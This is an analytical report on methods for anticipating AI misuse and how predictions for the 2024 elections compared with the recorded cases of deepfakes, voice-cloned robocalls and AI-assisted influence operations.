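# Anticipating New Forms of AI Misuse: Structured Foresight, Red Teams and the Test of the 2024 Elections

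## What does it mean to foresee a misuse that nobody has yet seen?

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break its developer's rules. In a malfunction, by contrast, the system goes wrong although its user means no harm. AI companies, governments and academic researchers try to identify misuses in advance, because by the time a misuse is seen in a released system, someone may already have been harmed. They borrow their methods from intelligence analysis, computer security and forecasting, but it is uncertain how well those methods work on AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, describes the evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management as limited. The 2024 elections allow a partial test, because many people published predictions about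 AI beforehand and several groups recorded what followed.

OpenAI found it hard to foresee how people would misuse GPT-3, a language model that it began opening to outside developers and researchers in June 2020. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018, with particular attention to influence operations, which are covert, coordinated efforts to shape opinion in a target population. OpenAI therefore aimed its first usage rules and detection tools at risks such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model. It later stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including producing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

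The company admits that it failed to anticipate some misuses, and that it anticipated others but underestimated how common they would be. These mistakes call for different remedies, so it matters which one an analyst has made.

OpenAI also got a detail wrong in the threat it had foreseen. Past influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles, so the company capped the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study of longer output showed that the caps had little effect on violations of OpenAI's policies. The company came to think short posts that amplify misleading content or drive engagement with it could be the greater danger.

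OpenAI's account covers only the misuse it detected and gives no breakdown by type. A competent influence operation has strong reasons to stay hidden, whereas a seller of medical spam may care less. So the account shows that the company's first list was too short, but not that political misuse was rare.

### Some terms

The racist role-play is a reason to count rule-breaking as misuse, alongside harm, because it broke OpenAI's rules even if nobody but the user saw it. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower term, "malicious use", which covers only intentional harm. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, defines the broader term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. This includes honest mistakes, and it leaves open the hard question of what a company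 could reasonably have foreseen.

A misuse is novel if nobody has yet observed it. It may be new in its form, in who commits it or in its scale. Medical spam existed long before GPT-3, but having a language model write it was new.

Discussions of AI and elections often refer to influence operations, deepfakes and cheap fakes. A deepfake is audio, an image or video that someone has made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Paris and Donovan, in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, coined the term "cheap fake" for deceptive media made without AI. The reference entry *Cheap fake* gives the example of a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that somebody slowed down so that she appeared drunk.

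The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, especially as AI-generated. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested for it in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained some support when the scandal was reported in text, but largely failed to when it was shown on video.

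### From a worry to evidence

Once someone has thought of a misuse, there is a fairly orderly way to find out how likely it is. For an AI system X and a malicious use Y, *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the inquiry into plausibility, performance and observed use.

Plausibility is the question of whether X can do Y even once. Suppose the worry is that a language model could help someone engineer a dangerous biological agent. The analyst works out which skills the task demands, specifies what would count as the model "doing" it, and then tests whether the model can. A red team, a group that plays the adversary, usually runs the test. Success at something close to Y may be enough, because later fine-tuning or better tools could close the gap, so Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin. Failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the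 task or the testers may not have found the right prompt. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem, and more testing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Performance is how well an AI system does a harmful task, and whether a bad actor would bother to use it. Goldstein and Sastry cite a field experiment in which Kreps and Kriner sent human-written and AI-written letters to 7,132 American state legislators. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few percent less often, so a campaign to fake the views of constituents could work. But a good result proves little if older tools do as well. In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, which caught the attention of policymakers. The exercise did not compare the chatbot with an ordinary search engine, so it did not measure marginal uplift, the improvement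 in a bad actor's results over what existing tools allow. Later studies that did measure uplift gave less clear-cut results.

Observed use concerns whether people do Y with X in the real world. Goldstein and Sastry look for the specific application, the actor and the frequency. They give the example of a fear that terrorists will ask a language model for new chemical weapons. In practice, the terrorists might ask for help with the timing and logistics of an ordinary attack, or the people asking about chemistry might work for a state that lacks chemists. One such request also means something very different from requests by dozens of groups. This evidence is direct but incomplete, and more data may not fix that, because the cases investigators catch may differ systematically from those they miss. It also can't establish what will happen next year, when both the models and their users' intentions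 may have changed.

In practice the stages overlap, and a real-world misuse can lead red teams to test for something they had never considered. In their short summary for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Goldstein and Sastry limit the framework to the likelihood of misuse and leave severity to further research.

### Where the candidates come from

All of this presupposes a Y. Goldstein and Sastry call finding one "Stage 0" and spend less than a page on it, because reviewing methods for thinking up threats is outside their scope. They name five sources of ideas: asking experts in different domains, analysing past misuse of related technologies, working from taxonomies of risk down to particular applications, considering what worries policymakers, and threat modelling, which means examining a high-risk system for vulnerabilities.

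They acknowledge that the later stages can reduce uncertainty only about misuses already on the list. If nobody asks whether an AI system with a synthetic voice and access to a radio could break into air traffic channels and cause a crash, no red team will test for the capability and no experimenter will check whether pilots would be fooled. A lab could carry out every later stage perfectly and still be surprised by a misuse it hadn't listed.

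The five sources also lean towards what people already know. Past incidents do so by definition. Policymakers tend to worry about threats they have heard about from the press or from experts, who themselves learned from earlier cases. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) describes taxonomies as largely retrospective. Threat modelling seems the most likely of the five to reveal something new because it starts from the system, but the analyst still has to imagine who would attack it and why. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds the same bias in the standard catalogues of attackers, which describe them by what they have done, although before a release the people of interest have not done anything yet.

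Some evidence suggests that a better first list is possible. Zhou and colleagues had language models play the parts of many people with a stake in a companion chatbot, linked them in a network and let them brainstorm. The resulting risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty, on a five-point scale, than those from a single model, with no loss of plausibility. In a second experiment, teams of young chatbot users who started from the network's list went on to identify more risks than teams who started from a list by 45 AI practitioners. These results are encouraging, but the study covers only one product and concerns risks in general, many of which involve no bad intent. Nobody has checked whether the risks that scored high for novelty came true.

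AI companies promise very little about how they will look for new kinds of risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks. Every company scored between 0 and 10 percent on commitment to a process for identifying new domains of risk, even though everything else in managing those risks depends on this step. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more than it promises, and Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that they assessed.

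### What a prediction can get right or wrong

A useful prediction of misuse specifies its form, actor, scale and effect. "AI will be misused in the election" is too vague to be useful, because almost anything would confirm it. Form, actor and scale correspond roughly to the application, actor and frequency that Goldstein and Sastry look for in observed use. Effect has to be added because Goldstein and Sastry set severity aside in their framework, and effect is usually what people fear most in elections.

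A forecast can identify the right technology but be wrong about who will misuse it and how. In the 1980s, as Goldstein and Sastry recount, American government analysts feared that the Soviets would break into US networks if the source code for encryption became public. The threat that emerged instead was criminals using encryption to hide what they were doing.

Comparing a prediction with the record gives one of four outcomes:

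| | The misuse occurred | The misuse did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone predicted it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Nobody predicted it, or someone judged it unlikely** | Miss | Correct dismissal, if someone had considered it |

The last cell counts a dismissal as correct only if somebody considered the misuse and said that it was unlikely. Without this condition, every misuse that nobody mentioned and nobody committed would count as a success, and all forecasters would have near-perfect records. Forecasters could also avoid misses by warning of everything, but they would then raise a great many false alarms. A fair count therefore needs all four cells for each part of the prediction separately.

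In an imagined case, an analyst predicts in March that, in the last week of a race for governor, supporters of one candidate will circulate a voice-cloned recording of the rival admitting to a bribe. The analyst expects at least 100,000 people to hear it and the rival to lose three percentage points. In October a volunteer for the first candidate does this, and 120,000 people listen. A local radio station exposes the fake the same afternoon. The rival polls at 48 percent both before and after the recording.

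The analyst scored a hit on form, actor and scale, and apparently a false alarm on effect. The effect is uncertain because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of more than four, so the predicted loss could easily have occurred without being detected. The polls don't support the claim that the recording changed votes, but they don't rule it out.

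Experimental results can easily lead forecasters to overestimate how much AI propaganda would affect an election. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment with 8,221 participants in which AI-written propaganda raised agreement with its claims by 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. Participants in an experiment read what the experimenter gives them. Outside the laboratory, Bengio and colleagues note, distributing content often costs more than producing it, and competing messages may dilute its effect. As of February 2026, they found little systematic evidence that real-world AI manipulation was widespread or more effective than manipulation by humans.

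### Predicting and preparing

In the governor's race, an election official who had never read the prediction and had forecast nothing could still have been ready, by arranging for local broadcasters to check suspicious recordings within hours. Bengio and colleagues accordingly list forecasting, which predicts events from past and present data, separately from scenario planning, which works out several plausible futures and how risks would arise in each.

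Forecasting and preparation succeed by different standards. A forecaster who gives many events a 5 percent chance does well if about one in twenty of them happens. Preparation does well if it is worth its cost. In the simplest case, where a measure would completely prevent a loss L that has probability p, it is worth buying at any cost below p × L. For example, a 5 percent chance of $2 million in damage justifies spending up to $100,000 to prevent it. Nineteen times in twenty the event will not happen, and the money will look wasted even though the decision was sound.

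Preparation can also be useful when a forecast is poor, provided it doesn't depend on the forecast's details. OpenAI's cap on output length was useful only if propagandists wanted long articles, but its general capacity to detect and respond to misuse could adapt to medical spam, which the company had not put high on its list. This supports using broad measures where forecasts are weak, as they often are. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, most of which had a success rate below 50 percent. However, Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on the effectiveness of broad measures to build society's resilience to AI.

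Preparation also makes predictions harder to score. If a warning leads a platform to block a cloned recording before anyone hears it, the warning will look like a false alarm to anyone who doesn't know what the platform blocked.

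## What AI misuse was predicted for the 2024 elections?

People began to warn about AI and the 2024 elections soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By July 2023, Axios was calling a rise in misinformation "near-certain" (*How AI will turbocharge misinformation*, 2023). A few groups worked more formally. Futurism covered one example, an analysis of language models and influence operations by researchers from Stanford, Georgetown and OpenAI. But most predictions that reached the public came from surveys, company announcements and individual opinion, and few gave a probability for a specific event.

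### Warnings from politicians, the press and surveys

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, collected some of the starkest warnings, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Carr and Köhler (2024) report in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, a review for the Munich Security Conference, that Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, likened AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb" in February 2024. A quiet year would be evidence against such warnings, but nobody specified how bad things would have to get to confirm them.

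Political consultants gave a more definite account at a London conference that April. Hetzner (2024) reported in *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn* that Joe Biden had won the presidency in 2020 by 44,000 votes across three states. Julius van de Laar, who had worked on Barack Obama's campaign, thought the next election would again turn on a few counties, where AI "might just make the difference". He pointed out that anyone could make fake automated calls (robocalls) with voice-cloning software at no cost. He specified the form of misuse, where it would matter and how it would work, but the effect he predicted would be very hard to test. A shift of 44,000 votes is well under one percent of the total in those states, so AI could have decided such an election without any poll detecting it.

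Other predictions were more specific about form and timing. GZERO Media's *Deepfake videos are a possible election threat* called deepfake videos "almost certainly the next frontier" after a run of fake images and audio. It cited Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the US Department of Homeland Security, who had warned that a deepfake video could be the "October surprise", a late revelation that upends a campaign. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* listed last-minute attempts to deter voters, invented events that would be hard to debunk, and real information dismissed as fake. It described these as things generated content can do and did not estimate how often they would happen.

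In a widely quoted survey for *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), the World Economic Forum asked 1,490 experts in September and October 2023 to pick up to five risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024. Fifty-three percent chose AI-generated misinformation and disinformation, second to extreme weather at 66 percent. The experts also rated how severe risks would be over two years, and misinformation and disinformation ranked first, with an average of 4.7 on a seven-point scale.

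News coverage conflated these two results. CNBC Africa reported that the Forum had ranked "AI-derived" misinformation above climate change and war for the next two years. The Forum's commentary did link the ranking to AI, but respondents had rated false information of every kind. They ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", a separate item, 29th out of 34.

The Forum also asked more than 11,000 business leaders about threats to their own countries. They ranked misinformation first in India, but sixth in the United States, 11th in the United Kingdom and 22nd in South Africa. The Forum asked different people different questions in the two surveys, so the gap between the results may mean little. But it would fit a tendency Simon and Altay describe, in which people think others are more easily misled than they are.

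In its commentary on the elections, the Forum wrote that false information could undermine the legitimacy of new governments and lead to unrest, terrorism or, in extreme cases, the collapse of a state. It hedged almost all of these effects with "could" or "may". It was firmer in predicting that overlapping campaigns would "likely" overwhelm social media companies, but it did not say how to judge whether a company had been overwhelmed.

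Alongside the Forum's survey, Simon and Altay cite *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), which asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved. Eighty-six percent thought that the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79 percent thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. But the question was about the next thirty years, so nothing that happened in 2024 could show these researchers to be right or wrong. Grace and colleagues also point out that respondents may have been concerned because they found a scenario likely or because they found it disastrous, and the answers don't show which.

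### What the companies prepared for

AI companies wrote about election misuse to prevent it, so they described its forms without giving probabilities. On 15 January 2024, OpenAI (2024) said it was working to anticipate three kinds of abuse: misleading deepfakes, influence operations at scale and chatbots impersonating candidates. In the same announcement, it banned applications that discourage people from voting, for instance by misstating who is eligible. It also banned applications for political campaigning because it did not yet know how well its tools could persuade individuals. OpenAI mentioned red teaming and feedback from users and partners as its methods, but did not say which method had identified which risk or who was likely to misuse its tools.

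Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) followed on 16 February. Since 2023 the company had been testing whether its model, Claude, would help with voter suppression, disinformation, and the profiling and targeting of voters. Some of its other tests, such as whether Claude treated candidates evenly, concerned the system's own errors rather than misuse. Anthropic also predicted that 2024 would bring uses of AI that developers had not anticipated. This was sensible given OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, but it was also almost certain to come true, because a single unanticipated use anywhere would confirm it.

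On the same day, technology companies announced *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) at the Munich Security Conference. PBS, in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024), counted 20 signatories, and the Munich Security Conference later listed 27. The signatories promised to try to prevent, detect and label convincing fakes of candidates, election officials and other key figures, as well as false information about when, where and how to vote.

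The accord's definition covers only audio, video and images, so it excludes AI-written articles and comments, which can make up much of an influence operation. OpenAI, however, had put influence operations on its own list a month earlier. The signatories acknowledged that cheap fakes could serve the same purposes as deepfakes, but they did not forecast how much of either would appear.

### The sceptics

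Several researchers argued in 2023 that AI would matter much less than people feared. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) wrote in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* that getting a false story into people's feeds costs far more than making it up, and that AI reduces only the cost of making it up.

They illustrate this with a 2023 hoax in which an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly affected the stock market. The image was poor, with fence bars that blurred into each other. It spread because the account that posted it had a blue check mark, which made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked just as well.

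Kapoor and Narayanan still expected "many more deepfakes" in the 2024 campaigns. They thought that if these reached voters, a major reason would be that platforms had withdrawn their protections against misinformation. They took voice cloning more seriously, as a new capability that can do harm without wide distribution, but they discussed it only as a tool for scams. A campaign that phones voters directly doesn't need to reach them through social media either.

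Their premise about distribution is open to dispute. Carr and Köhler argue that AI makes networks of fake accounts cheaper to run and harder to spot, which would lower the cost of distribution too. When Kapoor and Narayanan summarised their essay in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, one reader objected that AI could tailor its messages to each recipient and converse with them. Both objections are plausible, but the fake accounts would still have to attract real readers and the tailored messages would still have to persuade them.

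In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) respond to fears that generative AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, and personalise it to each reader. On quantity, they argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small, very active group, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumes most of the misinformation and already has as much as it wants.

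On quality, they note that forgers have had Photoshop for decades and that AI can also help reliable journalists. Because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as it does the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance. On personalisation, they point out that generative AI does not improve the systems that deliver a message to a chosen person, and that studies of targeted political advertising find small effects at best.

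This argument is strong for people's information as a whole, but weaker for a single fake that reaches a few thousand voters the night before they vote, which could do damage without changing the overall balance of information. Simon and colleagues also relied mostly on evidence from rich democracies and accepted that the effects might be larger elsewhere. They set aside as speculative the idea that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation.

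Sanderson, Messing and Tucker (2024), in *Misunderstood mechanics*, took a middle position in January 2024, arguing that many of the fears were overblown but that AI could still change the media in ways that did real harm. That was probably the safest view to hold, which also makes it hard to score as right or wrong. Simon, McBride and Altay (2024), in *AI's impact on elections is being overblown*, restated the sceptics' view on 11 September 2024. Many countries had already voted by then, so the article is a forecast mainly for the American election.

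### Forecasts with numbers

The most precise questions appeared on forecasting websites. Metaculus combines the probabilities that its users assign to future events. On 23 May 2023 it opened the question "Will a politician claim they lost a major election due to a 'deepfake'", covering any "image, video, or audio recording in a G20 country before 2025". When the question closed on 31 December 2024, the combined forecast from 187 users was 1 percent, and it resolved No.

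The crowd's 1 percent forecast on the last day was easy to make, because almost no time remained for the event to happen. Metaculus also scores the crowd over the whole time a question is open, and on that measure the crowd did badly. At any moment the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ q), where q is the probability the crowd gives to the outcome that eventually occurs. Certainty in the correct outcome scores 100 and a 50 percent forecast scores 0, so a negative score is worse than forecasting 50 percent throughout.

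The crowd's average was −51.7. Solving for q gives about 0.35, so the crowd scored as badly as if it had put the chance of Yes at 65 percent throughout. Since it ended at 1 percent, its forecast must have been above 65 percent at some point. For example, a steady forecast of about 75 percent for the first three quarters of the period and 1 percent for the last quarter would produce the same score.

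The crowd was less alarmed about attacks on voting systems. On the same day, Metaculus asked whether "a major attack on voting systems in a G20 country" would "be widely attributed to an AI before 2025". This question also resolved No, but its 75 forecasters earned an average score of 89.6, about what a steady forecast of 7 percent would have earned.

The deepfake question is a poor measure of how deepfakes affect votes, because a losing politician can blame a deepfake that had no effect or be unaware of one that changed many votes.

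On 11 June 2023, Metaculus asked whether Meta would claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior", Meta's term for covert networks of fake accounts, intended to influence the 2024 US presidential election. An earlier reading from 61 forecasters had a median of 73 percent. By the close, the forecast had fallen to 66 percent, from 64 forecasters. Metaculus scheduled the resolution for 31 March 2025 but still lists the question as closed and "waiting to be resolved".

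The wording may be part of the difficulty, because people could reasonably disagree about whether limited use of generative AI makes a network "AI-driven". DIGIT reported that, according to Meta, covert networks had made limited use of the technology and gained little from it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked a more precise question, which was whether any of Meta's threat reports for 2023 would indicate that a language model may have been used in an influence operation. It also named the web page that would be used to decide the answer. The crowd's final forecast was 16 percent, and the event did not happen.

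A precise forecasting question can still exclude the event its writer had in mind. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, one market was on whether someone would use AI voice synthesis to fabricate dirt on an opponent in the US presidential race. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a cloned voice of Biden told them not to vote. The market still resolved No, because its rules required a party or its allies to present the recording as evidence of wrongdoing.

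A second market, *Will there be a major deepfake scandal in the 2024 US presidential campaign?*, had the most complete definition. The deepfake had to aim at influencing the election, reach at least 100,000 voters, and still be believed by many people after being conclusively debunked. At one point after the New Hampshire calls, traders put the chance at 26 percent.

### The predictions compared

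A dash in the table means that the source made no definite claim.

| Date | Source and method | Form | Actor | Scale | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Metaculus, crowd forecast | Politician blames defeat on a deepfake | Losing politician | At least one case in the G20 | — |
| May 2023 | Metaculus, crowd forecast | AI attack on voting systems | — | At least one "major" attack in the G20 | — |
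| June 2023 | Metaculus, crowd forecast | AI-driven network of fake accounts | — | At least one that Meta reports | — |
| June 2023 | Kapoor and Narayanan, argument from costs | Deepfakes | — | Many more than before | AI adds little |
| July 2023 | Axios, journalism | Misinformation | — | A "near-certain" rise | — |
| 2023 | Simon and colleagues, review of research | More, better and personalised misinformation | — | Little extra consumption | Modest at best |
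| January 2024 | World Economic Forum, survey and commentary | False and synthetic content | Foreign and domestic | Widespread | Possible unrest and loss of legitimacy |
| January 2024 | Grace and colleagues, survey | False information, manipulation of opinion | — | — | — (covers thirty years) |
| January 2024 | OpenAI, red teaming and feedback | Deepfakes, influence operations, fake candidate chatbots, voter deterrence, personalised persuasion | — | — | — |
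| February 2024 | Anthropic, red teaming and automated tests | Disinformation, voter suppression, voter targeting, unforeseen uses | — | — | — |
| February 2024 | Tech accord, joint statement | Fake audio, video and images | — | — | Could mislead voters |
| February 2024 | Jourová, cited by Carr and Köhler, opinion | AI disinformation | — | — | Like an "atomic bomb" |
| April 2024 | Consultants cited by Hetzner, opinion | Targeted disinformation, robocalls | — | A few counties | Might decide the US election |
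| 2024 | Manifold traders, play-money market | Deepfake scandal | — | At least 100,000 voters | Many still believe it |

The actor column has the most blanks. Several entries are also too vague to score: Jourová's bomb metaphor, the Forum's warning of possible unrest, Axios' prediction of a rise of unstated size, and Anthropic's reference to unforeseen uses. The companies' lists can be checked for the forms of misuse they predicted, by finding out whether each one occurred and whether the lists missed a common one.

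The sceptics' predictions are also hard to disprove because they are vague. They put no number on a "modest" effect, and a shift of half a percentage point, though modest in a landslide, could decide a close race. Still, a clear case of AI content deciding a national election in a rich democracy would have counted heavily against them. A large number of deepfakes would not, since Kapoor and Narayanan had forecast them. If 2024 brought many deepfakes and no measurable change in any result, both they and OpenAI could fairly say that they had predicted it.

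## What AI misuse was recorded in the 2024 elections?

Nobody kept a complete record of AI misuse in the 2024 elections. Journalists and researchers collected cases, mostly from news reports, while AI developers and social media companies published figures on what they had blocked or removed. The totals range from 11 fakes that went viral in the EU and French elections to 590,000 image requests that Meta refused in one month.

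### Cases that reached the news

The magazine WIRED listed known uses of generative AI in elections around the world. Its *AI Election Project Methodology and Submission Information* required that each case had been found "in the wild" and that WIRED or another outlet was highly certain generative AI was involved. WIRED called its list "almost certainly an undercount".

Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, sorted all 78 cases on the list by whether someone had meant to deceive. They counted a fabricated recording of a candidate as deceptive, but not a parody, a speech that a candidate had openly translated with AI, or a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question. They found no deceptive intent in 39 cases. Of the other 39, four were financial scams that used deepfakes of politicians, leaving 35 cases of political deception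 worldwide.

Campaigning was the most common use without deceptive intent. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters campaigned with AI, they apparently just wanted to improve their materials. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages at meet-and-greets and had a clone of his voice read them out. In Venezuela, journalists used AI avatars as presenters to avoid government retribution. WIRED's list therefore covers AI use in general, and perhaps half of it is misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan were checking their own forecast, because they had predicted in 2023 that AI would add little to misinformation. However, their coding rule is simple enough for a critic to apply to the same list.

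The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, compiled a larger database of 215 incidents from media reports around the world, and a scientific panel vetted the findings. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year. At least one incident occurred in 80% of the countries, and 90% of the incidents involved making content, such as images, videos, audio messages or social media posts.

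Candidates and parties produced 25 percent of the incidents IPIE recorded, foreign actors 20 percent and others 9 percent. The remaining 46 percent had no known source. Foreign actors therefore account for a little more than a third of the incidents with a known source. That share is uncertain because foreign intelligence services try to hide their involvement, which makes them harder to identify than a party that posts an AI-made advert on its own page.

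The German Marshall Fund, an American policy organisation, kept a list of fakes called *Spitting Images*, which had 133 entries when Kapoor and Narayanan looked at it. To be included, a fake generally had to attract international media coverage or a fact-checker's analysis. Several fakes that told the same story at about the same time counted as one entry. The Fund left out AI-written text and relied mainly on English-language media. It started the list with September 2023 to include Slovakia's election. Shortly before that election, fake audio clips purported to capture a liberal party leader discussing vote rigging and raising the price of beer.

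Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted only fakes that went viral. The IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) puts their count at 16 for the UK general election and 11 for the EU and French elections combined. In The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024), the institute's researchers write that members of the public made most of the misleading AI content that went viral in Britain. Many of them said they were joking or trolling.

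The institute found more AI misuse in the United States than in elections earlier that year. Its study described the volume as "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate", according to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2024). The most common type was a smear that showed a candidate saying or doing something they had not. Others included fake celebrity endorsements, mostly made by Americans, and fake American news outlets linked to Russia and Iran.

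An earlier figure from the institute was much lower than IPIE's 80 percent of countries. TechInformed reported that the institute had found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, or 17 percent. The institute was looking for interference, whereas IPIE could count a country for a single reported use of AI, even an open one by a candidate. The institute also finished its count before the British, French and American elections.

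### Some of the cases

The best-known case was a phone call in New Hampshire that used a clone of President Biden's voice. Carr and Köhler report that it reached up to 25,000 voters before the Democratic primary in January 2024. The US Federal Communications Commission fined the perpetrator $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call played a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it almost as easily. It also could work only on people who believed that the president had phoned them in person to ask them to stay at home. Its effect on turnout is unclear.

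Taiwan voted the same month, and deepfake videos there promoted hoaxes such as a "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Microsoft traced them to an operation based in China and, according to Carr and Köhler, said this was the first time it had confirmed a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election. As in New Hampshire, people quickly exposed the deception.

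Other videos of Taiwanese politicians are harder to classify. In *Ideas*, a Microsoft podcast recorded after the American vote, Badanes, Daepp and Ness discuss an account on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that posted AI-generated videos of these politicians, all labeled as such. Some showed a serious politician singing a silly song. Ness asked one of the targets, the legislator Puma Shen, whether anyone believed the videos. Shen said that his own supporters did not, but that opponents and apolitical people might. Others might know a video was fake and still think it showed the sort of thing he would do.

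Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people in India used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information. Candidates in India, Pakistan and Indonesia also used AI heavily for their own audio and video messages. Daepp, who studied the technology in Taiwan and India with Ness, describes candidates who had a consultancy scan their bodies and record their voices to produce videos and personalised phone calls. She calls these authorised fakes. They use the New Hampshire technique with the candidate's consent, but voters may still wrongly believe that the candidate phoned them personally.

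Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom critics accuse of many human rights abuses, won Indonesia's presidency with the help of AI-generated cartoon avatars that made him look likeable. The avatars were not deepfakes, because nobody could mistake a cartoon for a recording, and they made no false statements. They were meant to soften the image of a candidate with a troubling record, as campaigns have always done. Kapoor and Narayanan note that cartoon avatars would have cost a presidential campaign very little with or without AI.

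Sexualised deepfakes did a different kind of harm, because they can drive people out of politics without changing any votes. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, told the British parliament that people had used AI to make pornographic fakes of women politicians, many of whom said they were left distressed or feeling "sick". He warned that further cases could discourage women from standing for office. Jackson and Conroy (2024), in *Apocalypse later?*, a study for the Atlantic Council, describe sexualised images of women candidates in Bangladesh's election. Such attacks fell disproportionately on women and LGBTQIA+ candidates in Brazil and Mexico, according to International IDEA's *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity*.

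A few cases involved only a false accusation that somebody had used AI. In August 2024, Donald Trump said that Kamala Harris had "A.I.'d" a photograph of the crowd at one of her rallies. Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and journalists had taken their own photographs. Jackson and Conroy distinguish this from the usual liar's dividend because Trump was denying evidence of his opponent's popularity rather than his own misconduct. In Britain, social media users wrongly concluded that a candidate whose profile picture looked edited did not exist, and he received online abuse.

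Some trackers exclude authentic material that was falsely called fake. The German Marshall Fund deletes an entry if the supposed fake turns out to be authentic and free of AI. That is reasonable for a map of deepfakes, but it also removes the record of the false accusation.

### What the companies saw

In October 2024, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of the year. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that only four of the networks had produced any content about elections, and that the total also included hackers who used ChatGPT to debug malware.

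Only one of the four networks, in Rwanda, dealt exclusively with an election. Its operators used ChatGPT to write batches of short partisan comments, which various accounts posted on X. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) reports that the first lead came from researchers at Clemson University. An Iranian operation wrote about the American election as well as Gaza, Venezuela and Scottish independence. An Israeli company produced comments on India's elections for less than a day before OpenAI intervened. The fourth network focused mainly on Azerbaijan and its neighbours but also commented on the European Parliament elections.

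OpenAI put all four operations in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which grades the impact of covert influence operations from one to six. Most of the posts it identified received few or no likes, shares or comments. Of the deceptive activity in OpenAI's case studies, a hoax about the use of AI reached the most people on social media. OpenAI published these findings about a month before the American election, so they don't cover the final weeks of the campaign.

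Anthropic took roughly 100 election-related enforcement actions in 2024, from warnings to bans for repeat offenders. *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that the violations Anthropic found in conversations about the American election were mainly political campaigning. Campaigning breaks the company's rules even when it deceives nobody, as when someone asks Claude to write an honest leaflet for a candidate. Claude produced only text at the time, so Anthropic's figures include no deepfakes. Election-related activity made up less than 0.5 percent of Claude's use over the year, and just over 1 percent in the weeks before the American vote.

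Meta published the most widely quoted figure. Clegg (2024), then the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation during the year's major elections. That total apparently includes misinformation on any subject, so AI's share of political misinformation alone could be higher.

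Meta's image generator also rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Biden, Trump, Harris and their running mates, JD Vance and Tim Walz, in the month before election day. Clegg does not say how many people made the requests or why they wanted the pictures. One user could easily have made a dozen requests, so the number is better evidence of demand for pictures of politicians than of attempted deception.

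Meta took down about 20 new covert influence operations in 2024, and Clegg described the operators' gains from generative AI as "incremental". He added that some operations had moved to platforms with fewer safeguards. US intelligence agencies linked Russia to fake videos about the American election that appeared on X and Telegram. Meta may therefore have seen little AI misuse partly because operators had gone elsewhere.

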